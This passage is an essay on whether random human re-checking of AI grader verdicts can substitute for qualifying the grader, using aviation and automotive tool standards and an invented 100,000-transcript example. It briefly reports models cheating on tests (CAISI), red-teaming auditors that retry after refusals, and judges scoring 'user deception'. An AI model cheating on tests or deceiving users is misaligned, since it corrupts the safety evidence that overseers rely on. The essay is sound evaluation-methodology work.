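# Sampled human review of AI evaluator verdicts as an alternative to qualifying the evaluator

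## AI evaluators, tool qualification and the idea of re-checking a sample

People who test AI systems for safety increasingly use other AI systems to evaluate the results. A test run can produce many thousands of conversations, and an AI evaluator decides whether the system under test broke a rule in each one. The resulting counts are used in a claim about how safe that system is. In sampled human review, people check the evaluator by judging a random sample of the conversations afresh. Their disagreements with the evaluator are used to estimate how often it was wrong across the whole run.

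The argument for sampled human review is based on an idea from safety engineering. Aircraft software standards require evidence that a software tool is fit for its job only when people rely on its output without verifying it. By the same reasoning, a tester who cannot show that an AI evaluator is reliable might instead keep checking a sample of its verdicts. The argument depends largely on whether checking a sample is enough like checking every verdict.

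### What graders and red-teaming systems produce

An *evaluator* is an AI system that grades another AI system's outputs or searches them for failures. An evaluator that only issues decisions is a *grader*, which practitioners also call an "autograder" or "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines such a judge as a function that takes one or more samples and an evaluation context and returns a score, a label, a ranking, a preference or a written rationale. A safety claim needs a simpler output, a decision on each item. This decision is the *verdict*, which is either "flag" for a violation or "pass" for none.

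*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows how a score becomes a verdict. CAISI wanted to find test runs in which a model had cheated. It gave several reviewer models the transcript, notes on the intended solution, and a rubric of known kinds of cheating with examples of what to include and exclude. Each reviewer model returned the categories that applied, a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI then combined their answers and reported a detection where the average confidence was 5 or more. A threshold of 7 would probably have produced fewer detections from the same scores.

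Much grading needs no AI. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that in tests of AI agents (systems that act through software tools over many steps), the grader may simply match the final answer against a key or run unit tests. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work alongside people, uses LLM judges only where software cannot compute the result from the state of the test environment. The items that reach an AI grader therefore tend to be those without a mechanical answer key, so checking them independently usually requires a person.

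In automated red-teaming, AI models probe a system adversarially for weaknesses as well as grading it. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a tool in which a researcher writes a "seed instruction", a short plain-language description of a scenario to try. An auditor model builds the scenario, inventing whatever tools and documents it needs, and converses with the target model over many turns. If the target refuses, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another approach. A judge model then quotes the important passages and scores the transcript on 36 dimensions by default, such as "user deception". The tool has since moved to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a collaboration with the red team of the UK AI Security Institute, and comes with over 170 seed instructions.

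*CART* (2026) similarly separates the role of writing tests from that of judging the results, and uses each test to help choose the next. Its experiments suggest this separation is useful because the model that writes the most effective tests is not necessarily the best judge.

At the end, a person often receives a list of findings. In the red-teaming framework of *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), each finding has a title, a description with the chain of evidence, a risk type, a severity and a suggested fix, and the software discards any finding that lacks a required field. A finding is in effect a flag with reasons attached. The list does not include anything the search missed.

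### Why nobody reads everything

The number of transcripts makes it hard for people to review them all. In its pilot, Anthropic ran 111 seeds with five auditor models, producing 555 transcripts for each of 14 targets. Five judge models scored every transcript, giving 2,775 sets of scores per target. The company says that without automated judging, researchers would face hundreds or thousands of transcripts, often tens of thousands of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). CAISI calls manual review of every transcript infeasible at the scale of its testing. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers from the British and American government institutes and several other groups, tells analysts with large datasets to read a sample. At ten minutes each, 100,000 transcripts would take one reader more than 16,000 hours,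 or roughly eight working years.

Human review costs more when it requires experts. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives clinical summaries and diagnostic interpretation as tasks where only a specialist can judge whether an answer is adequate. RAND, the American research organisation, says the cost and slowness of expert grading limit the evaluation of language models at scale. Testers would most like to spend less on experts in specialised scientific and safety-critical fields, but RAND also reports that existing LLM judges are biased and disagree with experts, particularly in those fields.

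So the grader needs checking too, and if another AI system checks it, that system needs checking in turn. Kirgis and colleagues address this risk of infinite regress. They argue that reading a fixed text for one specific behaviour is far easier than acting coherently across thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent grader. This is a fair reason to expect a grader to do well, but it doesn't give the error rate of a particular grader on a particular run, which a safety claim needs.

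### Qualifying a tool or verifying its output

*Tool qualification* is the process of showing that people can rely on a software tool for a stated use without verifying its output. In civil aviation, a tool needs qualification when it replaces, shortens or automates a required activity and nobody verifies the result, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020). The Forum is a user group of the two bodies that publish the aviation software standards, and its paper has no official standing.

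*Output verification* means checking a tool's output by means independent of the tool. Compilers, which translate source code into instructions a machine can run, are a common example. A faulty compiler could put an error into an aircraft's software, but the Forum for Aeronautical Software notes that typical aerospace projects leave the compiler unqualified because system and software testing verifies its output.

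A test-coverage checker, by contrast, reports which parts of a program the tests have exercised. According to *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015), its purpose is to show that the tests are adequate or to supply the data for improving them. A faulty checker cannot add an error to the program, but it can report untested code as tested, and then nobody writes the missing test. Redoing its work by hand would defeat the purpose of having it, so a project that relies on the report has good reason to qualify the checker. IBM offers, at extra cost, a package of documents, source files and test results to help customers qualify its Logiscope coverage checker under an earlier edition of the aviation standard.

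An AI grader is more like the coverage checker than the compiler. Its verdicts do not make the tested model more dangerous, but every bad transcript it passes is recorded as evidence of safety. Aviation rules offer a choice between showing that a tool deserves trust and checking its output. Those rules do not bind people who test chatbots, but testers can use the same choice.

### The proposal

The proposal takes the second option but has people re-check only a sample. The tester runs the evaluator on every item and then freezes its verdicts, which form the *batch*. The tester draws items from the batch at random, with known selection probabilities. People judge each sampled item for themselves, and the tester compares their decision, the *reference verdict*, with the evaluator's. The tester then uses the disagreements to estimate the error rate in the batch, with an allowance for an unlucky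 draw. The safety claim rests on this estimate instead of on qualifying the evaluator.

Sampled review is attractive partly because the tester does not need to explain why the grader works or rely on a promise from its supplier. The method does require a trustworthy reference verdict. *HAS-Bench* describes a common precaution: two reviewers independently label each sampled item using the same rubric as the LLM judge, and a third settles their disagreements. Dubois and colleagues say that raters should ideally not see the automated result or know what result the researcher hopes for. These precautions improve the reference verdict, but it can still be wrong.

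The sample's error rate also applies only to the batch it was drawn from. The grader may perform differently on next month's transcripts, which may come from a different model. The number of violations in a batch of provoked conversations does not show how common violations would be in ordinary use. Anthropic warns that Petri's overall scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, since many of the seeds are not designed to elicit the behaviour that a given score measures.

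### How this differs from validating a grader in advance

Testers already compare AI graders with people, usually before they use the grader. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, tells testers to validate LLM judges against human judgements on a representative sample. Practice is often looser. In the approach that Kim describes as common, researchers collect expert ratings on a convenience sample and compute how well the LLM agrees with them. If agreement passes a threshold, they rely on the LLM alone and leave the human ratings out of the analysis.

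Such a check can show high accuracy. Dubois and colleagues built a grader to detect when an agent refuses its task, compared it with human labels on 400 samples, and found that it chose the right one of four labels 99.0% of the time. But a validation set measures something different from a random sample of the batch, partly because it contains a different mix of cases. Kirgis and colleagues recommend a balanced subset with examples from each class, and Dubois and colleagues suggest deliberately including near-threshold cases, with synthetic examples if some grades are rare. A set built this way is useful for finding the weak points of a rubric, but unless the tester reweights the results to match the batch, it gives a poor estimate of the error rate in a batch where perhaps one transcript in fifty contains a violation.

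The other difficulty is that agreement measured in one setting may not hold in another. Kim cites work by Kumar and colleagues on empathic communication, in which agreement between experts and LLMs ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of the task, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A grader validated on the easy aspects could do badly on a batch full of the hard ones. Changing the model inside the grader raises the same doubt, and Dubois and colleagues say the entire setup then needs validating again.

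Advance validation is still useful, since a tester would be foolish to run 100,000 transcripts through an untried grader. The proposal adds human judgements from the batch itself and uses them as the evidence for the claim. Kim argues for a similar reversal of roles, in which human ratings on a designed subsample are the quantity of interest and the LLM's ratings are auxiliary data.

### A running example

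The calculations from here on use an invented case. A developer tests a model and collects 100,000 transcripts. The grader flags 2,000 and passes 98,000. The developer and the human reviewers can see only these totals. Suppose the truth is as follows.

| | Real violation | No violation | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Grader flags** | 1,600 correct flags | 400 false alarms | 2,000 |
| **Grader passes** | 490 misses, 10 of them severe | 97,510 correct passes | 98,000 |
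| **Total** | 2,090 | 97,910 | 100,000 |

This batch contains 490 *misses*, which are real violations that the grader passed, and 400 *false alarms*, which are acceptable transcripts that it flagged. False alarms waste reviewers' time and make the model look worse than it is, but misses matter more to a safety claim because they overstate the model's safety.

A *severe miss* is a miss whose consequences alone would change the safety conclusion. Kirgis and colleagues contrast a coding agent that fails through a minor syntax error with one that fails by deleting an entire branch of a project's code. Both add one to a count of failures. But if the developer claims that the agent never destroys its users' work, a single overlooked deletion refutes the claim, while a few hundred overlooked minor errors might not. Ten of the 490 misses are severe.

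The hypothetical grader is right on 99,110 of its 100,000 verdicts, about the same agreement rate as the refusal detector had in validation, but it misses 490 of the 2,090 real violations. Ten of those misses are severe, and their "pass" verdicts are identical to the other 97,990.

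## When a tool's output counts as verified

The case for re-checking a sample instead of qualifying the grader has three premises:

1. A project need not qualify a tool if it verifies the tool's output.
2. When people re-check a random sample of a grader's verdicts, the result puts an upper limit on the grader's error rate in the batch.
3. Putting an upper limit on a tool's error rate is a way of verifying its output.

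If all three premises are true, a developer who re-checks a suitable sample does not need to qualify the grader. Premise 2 is statistical and holds as long as the sample is random and the reference verdicts are correct. Premises 1 and 3 depend on what "verify" means, which safety standards for aircraft and cars cover in some detail. Those standards serve here as a model and do not bind AI developers, except perhaps those whose systems go into aircraft or cars.

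To illustrate premise 3, suppose reviewers re-read 1,000 passes drawn at random from the 98,000 in the running example. On average they would find 5 of the 490 misses. If they found 5, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of all the passes are misses. It is less clear that the developer would then have verified the grader's output.

### The rule for airborne software

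The main standard for software in civil aircraft is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, issued an equivalent text as ED-12C. Premise 1 comes from section 12.2 of DO-178C, which requires a tool to be qualified only where nobody verifies its output.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had already accepted the principle under the previous edition, DO-178B. In a comment on a draft EASA memorandum, *Proposed CM-SWCEH-002 Issue 1*, the British company QinetiQ argued that a tool that writes source code automatically needs qualifying only if nobody verifies its output as they would a human programmer's. EASA agreed in its response that a tool needs qualifying only if its outputs are not verified.

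Under this DO-178C rule, a project may verify a tool's output by combining reviews, analyses and checks by other tools, but together they must satisfy every verification objective that applies to the output, as the consultant Frédéric Pothon explains in *Dissimilar tools* (2015). Glancing through a few results and finding them sensible would not be enough. DO-330, the companion standard on tool qualification, has a parallel rule for tools used to build other tools. Its condition is that the output be "verified as specified in section 6", as quoted in the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (2017).

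If nobody verifies a tool's output, the amount of qualification work depends partly on what a tool error could do. Pothon summarises the three criteria DO-178C uses to judge this. A tool meets criterion 1 if its output becomes part of the airborne software, so a tool error could put a fault into the aircraft. It meets criterion 2 if it automates a verification step and could miss an error, and the project also uses its result to justify cutting some other verification or development work. Any other tool that could miss an error falls under criterion 3.

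The criterion and the criticality of the software together determine the tool qualification level, or TQL. Software levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where its effects would be minor. A circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), gives these combinations:

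| What a tool error could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Criterion 1:** put a fault into the software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| **Criterion 2:** miss a fault, where the project also cuts other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| **Criterion 3:** miss a fault, with no such cut | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The levels differ a good deal in effort. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a TQL-1 tool must meet 76 objectives and a TQL-5 tool only 14. At TQL-5 the project treats the tool as a black box and needs no evidence about how its makers developed it.

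An AI grader cannot insert a fault into the model it grades, so criterion 1 does not apply. The grader falls under criterion 3 if the developer uses its verdicts only to replace human grading. It would fall under criterion 2 if the developer also used a low violation count to justify cancelling a planned round of expert red-teaming. Pothon gives the comparable example of a code analyser whose results justify dropping certain tests, and notes that criteria 2 and 3 differ only in the credit a project claims.

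In aviation, the qualification that sampled review is meant to avoid would be fairly light, but it could still be hard for an AI grader to meet. According to Pothon, confidence in a tool at TQL-5 depends mostly on accurate and complete requirements for the tool and on representative tests. An engineer can require a code generator to produce one exact sequence of code for a given design element, but specifying exactly which transcripts count as deceiving a user is much harder.

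### Confirming the work that the tool replaced

According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, independently verifying the output is enough for a tool that could insert an error, such as a code generator. For a tool that could only miss an error, the independent verification must also confirm the activity that the tool eliminates, reduces or automates. The Forum's papers are not official guidance, but there is a good reason for the added condition.

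A tester who examines or runs generated code may find the code generator's mistakes, but examining a checking tool's report won't reveal what the tool missed. A report that lists no gaps looks the same whether the program has none or the tool overlooked them. The only way to tell is to repeat the tool's examination or do other work that would expose the same faults.

In the running example, the grader reads each of 100,000 transcripts and decides whether the model broke a rule. Suppose people re-read all 2,000 flagged transcripts. At ten minutes each, this takes about 333 hours. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they find all 400 false alarms but none of the 490 misses, because every miss is in a transcript the grader passed. They have confirmed the grader's work on only 2% of the transcripts, and the developer cites the other 98% as evidence of safety. If people re-read those too, there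 would be little reason to use a grader.

A cheaper option is to have a second AI grader confirm the first. Pothon considers the aviation equivalent, in which a project compares the results of two separately developed tools. In his view, unqualified tools earn no credit however many are used ("n x 0 = 0"), so at least one of the two has to be qualified. The project must also show that the tools would not make the same mistake, which he takes to rule out shared code libraries and perhaps even a shared programming language. Two graders built on language models with overlapping training data would have trouble meeting that requirement.

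Pothon published this position as his own view after the Forum for Aeronautical Software could not reach a consensus on the topic and withdrew the proposed paper. He also reports that using two unqualified tools has sometimes been acceptable in practice for simple tasks, such as comparing two files. Judging a long conversation is much less mechanical, so this exception has little relevance to AI graders.

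### Whether a sample would satisfy DO-178C

If the condition about confirming the activity is taken literally, premise 3 fails. After the reviewers have re-read 1,000 passes, nobody has confirmed the grader's work on the other 97,000, and on average 485 misses remain in the record as passes. By contrast, when testing exposes a compiler fault, the project corrects the program and tests it again, aiming for a program with no known errors. A developer who finds 5 misses in a sample can infer that there are probably hundreds more, but cannot locate them from the sample.

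The best reply is that the activity the grader automates depends on what the developer means to report. If the result is a rate, such as "the model broke the rule in 2% of test conversations", the grader has automated a measurement. Reviewers can repeat that measurement without the grader, though less precisely, by judging a random sample of the transcripts. The developer can compare their estimate with the grader's figure and correct the figure if the two differ. On this view, the output that needs verifying is a single number, and the sample verifies it independently.

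I think this reply succeeds for rates, and it also shows where premise 3 goes wrong.

Human review of a sample of verdicts can bound the grader's error rate. That bound can verify a reported rate, but it does not verify individual verdicts or a claim that something never happened. For example, to support a claim that an agent never destroyed a user's work, the grader has to search every transcript, and the human reviewers recheck only about 1% of them. Even with a very low error rate, the grader could have missed a case that makes the claim false.

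Another argument for a sample starts from the purpose of qualification, which Pothon describes as making sure that a tool gives at least as much confidence as the process it replaces. Here the grader replaces human readers, who would also overlook violations in 100,000 transcripts. If the sample showed that the grader misses no more than they do, the developer would lose nothing by using it. This is a reasonable argument that the grader is fit for its job, but that is what qualification is supposed to show. Pothon also mentions that engineers validate tools on representative samples of their inputs. In aviation terms, a re-checked sample may be closer to a small qualification exercise for one batch than to output verification.

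### Tool confidence in road vehicles

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers software tools in clause 11 of part 8. Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues describe the 2011 edition's two-step procedure in a paper also titled *ISO 26262*. The project first evaluates each tool in the setting where people use it to determine its tool confidence level. It then qualifies the tool if that level requires it.

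The evaluation begins with tool impact. According to *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, by Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch, a tool has impact level TI2 if its failure could inject a safety-related fault into the product or leave such a fault undetected. Otherwise it has level TI1 and needs no qualification. An AI grader could leave a fault undetected, so it would be at TI2.

For a tool at TI2, the project estimates how likely it is that the tool's errors will be prevented or detected. The standard has three levels of tool error detection. TD1 applies where there is a "high degree of confidence" that a malfunction and its erroneous output will be prevented or detected, TD2 where the confidence is medium, and TD3 in all other cases. These lead to tool confidence levels TCL1, TCL2 and TCL3 respectively. A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. A poor tool can reach TCL1 if the surrounding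 checks are good, so the rating is little evidence of the tool's own quality.

Slotosch and colleagues applied the procedure to 37 tools that an automotive project used to develop software. With the checks already in place, 11 of the tools were at TCL2 or TCL3 and would have needed qualification. The project then added more checks, most of which took little effort. In one type of check they describe, a log file records every call to a compiler and a person inspects it for wrong settings. The added checks brought 10 of the 11 tools to TCL1. The result comes from a company that sells software for this kind of analysis, but it shows that the automotive procedure lets a project replace qualification with added checks.

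Premise 1 therefore holds under ISO 26262 if "verified" is replaced by a judgement about how likely detection is, but it does not hold under every standard. Slotosch and colleagues note that IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, classifies each tool in isolation and offers no way to avoid qualifying tools in its highest class, T3. T3 covers tools whose output contributes to the executable program, so a grader would not normally belong to it.

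### How much confidence is high

A project could propose the re-checked sample as one of these added checks and argue for TD1. The standard does not quantify "high degree of confidence", and Wildmoser and colleagues observe that it specifies what an evaluation report must contain but leaves the evaluation process largely open. The wording also concerns likelihood, so it suits a statistical method better than a requirement that every output be correct would.

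Much then depends on what counts as an error. Slotosch and colleagues have analysts list "potential" tool errors, general descriptions such as "loss of data in an output file" rather than particular bugs. For a grader, an analyst might list "passes a real violation". A random sample of 1,000 passes has a better than 99% chance of including at least one of the 490 misses, so it is very likely to reveal this kind of error. With errors defined this broadly, the developer has a fair claim to TD1.

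Suppose instead that the analyst lists narrower errors, such as "passes violations in conversations that switch language". If only a few of the misses are of this kind, the sample could easily contain none of them. In Slotosch and colleagues' method, a tool's detection level is the worst level among its potential errors, so one narrow error that probably wouldn't appear in the sample is enough to rule out TD1. Wildmoser and colleagues advise against error descriptions that are too coarse to match with a suitable check or so fine that they create unnecessary work. This advice is sensible, but two careful analysts could follow it and still reach different confidence levels for the same grader and sample.

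TD1 also requires that the malfunction *and its erroneous output* be prevented or detected. The sample would very probably detect the malfunction, but it would miss about 485 of the 490 erroneous verdicts. A developer could argue that the erroneous output is the violation count, which the sample would show to be too low. The same distinction between a rate and individual verdicts decides the matter under DO-178C. ISO 26262 leaves more room to argue for a sample because detection only has to be likely, but a strict assessor could still refuse TD1.

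Software can detect some other grader failures without human judgement. Wildmoser and colleagues describe a technique in which analysts ask whether each output file could contain too many items, too few, or wrong ones. For 100,000 transcripts, software can check that there are 100,000 verdicts, which would catch cases where the grader skips an item and the developer's software records a pass. Human reviewers can then spend their time on verdicts that are present but wrong.

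### Coverage of the output in airborne hardware

The rules for airborne electronic hardware come closest to covering partial checking. Engineers who design custom chips for aircraft follow the DO-254 standard, which dates from 2000. It lets a project skip qualifying a tool if the project independently assesses the tool's output, but it explains little about what that assessment involves. *How Do You Qualify Tools for DO-254 Programs?*, by Lange, Reeve and Wiltgen, reports that project teams used this route for years, often without sufficient evidence, and that regulators responded with additional objectives.

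Objective CD-10, on independent assessment, has the same wording in the FAA's *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022), advisory circular AC 20-152A, and in EASA's *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2020). An applicant who wants to rely on independent assessment should propose one that verifies that the tool's output is correct, and justify that there is "sufficient coverage of the tool output". The completeness of the assessment should depend on the design or verification objectives that the project uses the tool to satisfy.

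The text around the objective is stricter than the word "sufficient," which alone seems to leave room for a sample. Just before the objective, the FAA explains that the purpose of assessing the output is "to completely cover, with an independent means," the errors that a tool could introduce or fail to detect. A little earlier, it excuses applicants from a formal review of the tool's known problems if they have "completely and independently assessed" its output. Checking only 1% of the output seems inconsistent with both passages.

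During the consultation on the draft, a commenter, Alexandre Jordan, asked EASA whether "sufficient" meant 100% coverage. EASA replied in *Regular update of AMC-20* (2020) that it had set no quantitative target, so as not to be too prescriptive, and that "sufficient" was a qualitative notion meaning high rather than low coverage of the output. This leaves open checking less than all of the output, but it does not help a developer who has re-read 1,000 of 98,000 passes, since about 1% is low coverage on any ordinary reading.

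The developer's best argument is that CD-10 links completeness to the tool's objectives. If the objective is to estimate a rate, 1,000 randomly chosen items may be enough, because the share of the output that people have read matters much less than the size of the sample and how they drew it. An opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as precise for a large country as for a small city. "Coverage" would then mean how well the assessment meets its objective. This reading is a stretch, because EASA's explanation was about coverage of the output itself.

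Industry practice offers some further support for accepting a partial check in place of qualification. Lange and colleagues describe teams that test a chip design in a simulator and then rerun "at least a sufficient subset of the tests" on a more detailed simulation or on the physical hardware. If the results agree, the team treats the simulator's output as independently assessed and does not qualify the simulator. This account is not neutral, because two of the three authors are consultants and the third works for Siemens, which sells such simulators.

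Agreement on a subset of cases gives stronger grounds for trusting the rest of a simulator's output than the rest of a grader's. Engineers choose the subset of tests deliberately and trace the results to the chip's requirements, while a random sample of transcripts has no such structure. A simulator is also likely to repeat its mistakes, so any test that uses a feature it handles wrongly may reveal the fault. A language model, however, can judge one transcript correctly and fail on another that seems very similar. Random selection partly makes up for this because it supports a conclusion about the unread transcripts without assuming that the grader is consistent, but the conclusion is only about how many errors there are.

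DO-254 also exempts tools that assess whether verification testing is complete, including coverage checkers, which AI graders resemble in other respects. The FAA limits this exemption to tools that measure whether tests have exercised the design's code, because that measurement does not show that the testing was complete or effective. If a tool generates its own tests and uses coverage to decide when verification is finished, the FAA treats it as a verification tool that may need qualification. An automated red-teaming system is more like that test-generating tool than an exempt coverage checker if it writes its own scenarios and a developer cites its failure to find problems as evidence of safety.

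### What the official texts leave undecided

The FAA, EASA and Forum for Aeronautical Software texts discussed above neither accept nor reject a random sample as verification of a tool's output, and neither do the published accounts of ISO 26262. EASA's answer about "sufficient" coverage comes closest, but it concerns how much of the output to check, not how to choose which part people check. A developer who calls sampled review "the aviation approach" to unqualified tools would be claiming more than these documents support.

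An aircraft manufacturer could still propose sampled review. Both hardware documents describe one acceptable means of compliance and allow others. EASA must approve any alternative, which has to meet the relevant requirements and ensure an equivalent level of safety. An applicant could argue that a large enough random sample meets these conditions for a particular tool and claim, and the authority would decide. AI developers usually have no such authority to ask about their graders, so they have to persuade whoever relies on the safety claim.

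### Verified output earns less credit than a qualified tool

Even if an authority accepted the sample as verification, the developer would not gain everything that qualification can provide. Pothon makes this point about code generators. A project that uses an unqualified generator and verifies the code can claim credit for some of the verification objectives for source code, but using the tool does not justify reducing its testing. A project with a qualified generator may also be able to claim credit for some of the later testing, depending on how much qualification work it has done.

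To qualify a code generator, engineers write tests for representative classes of input, run them, and check that together they cover the tool's requirements. Pothon notes that some of this work is equivalent to tests that the project would otherwise have to run on the software. Engineers who only verify the output have not done that work, so they have no basis for reducing the project's testing. EASA made a similar distinction in its reply to QinetiQ, saying that an applicant who seeks credit for using a tool to meet an objective intends to rely on the tool for that objective instead of verifying its output.

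Slotosch and colleagues also point out that qualified tools can save work by removing some of the checks that unqualified tools require, and that the best balance depends on the project. Re-reading 1,000 passes takes about 167 hours at ten minutes each. A developer who relies on sampled review has to repeat that work for each new batch, unless there is some reason to carry the result over. A developer who had managed to qualify the grader could reuse it for the same purpose without repeating the exercise.

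For the developer in the running example, the credit would cover the violation rate in this batch of 100,000 transcripts. It would not extend to cancelling a planned round of expert red-teaming on the grounds that the grader had found few violations. That kind of use moves a tool from criterion 3 to criterion 2, where aviation rules require more evidence about the tool if the software is at level A or B.

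## Which verdicts to re-check: passes, flags and red-team findings

A developer who uses sampled review has to choose which verdicts people will re-read. That choice determines which of the grader's error rates the developer can estimate, and those rates differ widely. Flags are the natural place to start, because there are only 2,000 of them and each marks something the model may have done wrong, but re-reading them reveals none of the grader's misses.

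### Four measures of one grader

Someone who asks how accurate the grader is could mean any of these figures from the running example:

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Name in other fields |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| **Overall agreement** | 99,110 / 100,000 | 99.1% | accuracy |
| **Share of flags that are correct** | 1,600 / 2,000 | 80% | precision |
| **False omission rate** | 490 / 98,000 | 0.5% | elusion |
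| **Miss rate** | 490 / 2,090 | 23.4% | 100% minus recall, or 100% minus sensitivity |

Overall agreement is the measure that makes the grader look best, and it is the least informative. Violations are rare in this batch, so nearly all verdicts are correct passes. A program that passed every transcript without reading it would agree with perfect reviewers 97.9% of the time while missing all 2,090 violations. Agreement also counts misses and false alarms equally. A grader with 800 false alarms and only 90 misses would have the same 99.1% agreement, but its miss rate would be 4.3%.

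*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) reports that early studies of LLM judges relied mainly on correlation with human judgements to show that the judges worked. When violations are rare, correlation is less distorted than raw agreement, but it still combines misses and false alarms into one number.

The false omission rate is the 490 misses divided by all passes, or the chance that a randomly chosen pass is a missed violation. The miss rate is the same 490 misses divided by all real violations, or the chance that the grader passes a real violation.

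A low false omission rate may only mean that violations are rare. Suppose the same grader, with the same miss and false-alarm rates, graded 100,000 transcripts containing only 209 violations. It would miss about 49, and its false omission rate would fall from 0.5% to 0.05%. For this reason, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge by two probabilities conditional on the true label: the chance that it accepts a correct response and the chance that it rejects an incorrect one. The miss rate is one minus the second probability.

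### The rate that a safety claim needs

A developer's claim that the model broke the rule in about 2% of test conversations depends on the number of violations in the batch, which is the correct flags plus the misses. The number of misses is the false omission rate multiplied by the number of passes, so 0.5% of 98,000 gives 490.

The raw flag count of 2,000 happens to be close to the true count of 2,090 because the 400 false alarms nearly offset the 490 misses. Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge's errors cancel exactly at only one true rate. At any other rate, the judge's raw score is biased. The developer can't tell from the flags alone how close the batch's true rate is to the one where the errors cancel.

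Other claims depend on the grader's ability to notice violations. A developer might say that testing would have exposed a certain behaviour if the model had shown it, or that the grader finds nearly all violations so that engineers can fix them. To support either claim, the developer needs to know the grader's miss rate, and a grader that passes almost one violation in four does not support them.

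A grader can have a low false omission rate and still miss a large share of violations. The earlier sample of 1,000 passes put an upper bound on misses of about 1% of all passes, or 980 out of 98,000. If the grader had missed 980 violations and correctly flagged 1,600, its miss rate would be 38%. A safety report should therefore convert the percentage into a number of possible misses and compare it with the number of violations found.

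### What each sampling frame can estimate

A *sampling frame* is the list of items from which someone draws a sample. The developer could use the flags, the passes or the whole batch as the frame.

If the developer samples only from the flags, it can estimate only the share of flags that are correct. A sample of 500 flags would contain about 100 false alarms, so the developer could infer that about 1,600 of the 2,000 flags are real violations. Reporting 1,600 as the corrected count would be less accurate than reporting the original 2,000, because the true total, including misses, is 2,090.

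A developer who samples only passes can estimate the false omission rate and the number of misses, but needs the number of correct flags as well to calculate the miss rate. Assuming that all 2,000 flags were correct would give a miss rate of 490 out of 2,490, or 19.7%, which understates the true rate of 23.4%.

By sampling from the whole batch, the developer can estimate all four measures from one sample, but few of the sampled items are informative. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 flags and 980 passes. Only about 21 of the 1,000 would be real violations, so the estimate of the miss rate would be very rough.

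It is usually better to sample flags and passes separately and then combine the results, a method called *stratified* sampling. Suppose reviewers read 500 flags and 1,000 passes. Each sampled flag represents 4 flags in the batch, and each sampled pass represents 98 passes. If the reviewers find 400 correct flags and 5 misses, the developer estimates 1,600 correct flags and 490 misses, which gives the right miss rate of 23.4%. The developer has to calculate separately how many of each to read.

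### Verification bias

This method fails badly if the developer forgets the weights. In the last example, the reviewers saw 405 real violations, 5 of which the grader had missed. Without weights, that gives a miss rate of 1.2%, about a twentieth of the true figure, because the reviewers read a quarter of the flags but only about 1% of the passes.

Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. Doctors usually order a definitive but invasive test, such as a biopsy, for patients with abnormal screening results, so the data include few of the people whose disease the screening test missed. Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an invented example of 500 patients in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have the disease. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and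 5 of those have the disease. Among the patients who have biopsies, the scan catches 50 of the 55 cases, an apparent sensitivity of 91%.

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It applies the disease rate among the biopsied patients in each group to everyone in that group. Two-thirds of the 100 abnormal scans gives 67 cases, and one-eighth of the 400 normal scans gives 50. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cases, which lowers its estimated sensitivity to 57%. The weights of 4 and 98 in the running example make the same correction.

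The correction assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. For a grader, the equivalent assumption is that reviewers choose at random within the flags and within the passes. Suppose they instead read the 1,000 passes that looked most suspicious and found 100 misses. Multiplying by 98 would give 9,800 misses, twenty times the true number. Those 100 misses would be worth finding, but they cannot be scaled up because they come from a targeted sample.

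Even when the assumption holds, the result may depend on very few cases. In Cronin and Vickers's example, finding one diseased patient instead of two among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. They also cite a 2004 study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had found no missed cases. They calculate that one missed case would have cut the figure to 70%. In the running example, finding 3 misses instead of 5 in the sample of passes would imply a miss rate of 15.5%, and finding 7 would imply 30%.

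A related bias arises when passes and flags get different checks. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that a test will look more accurate than it is if positive results go to a better reference test than negative ones. A developer who sends flags to specialists and passes to cheaper generalists risks the same bias, because the generalists may agree with a pass that a specialist would have called a miss.

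These are easy mistakes to make. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review in which 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals had verification bias.

### The elusion test in litigation

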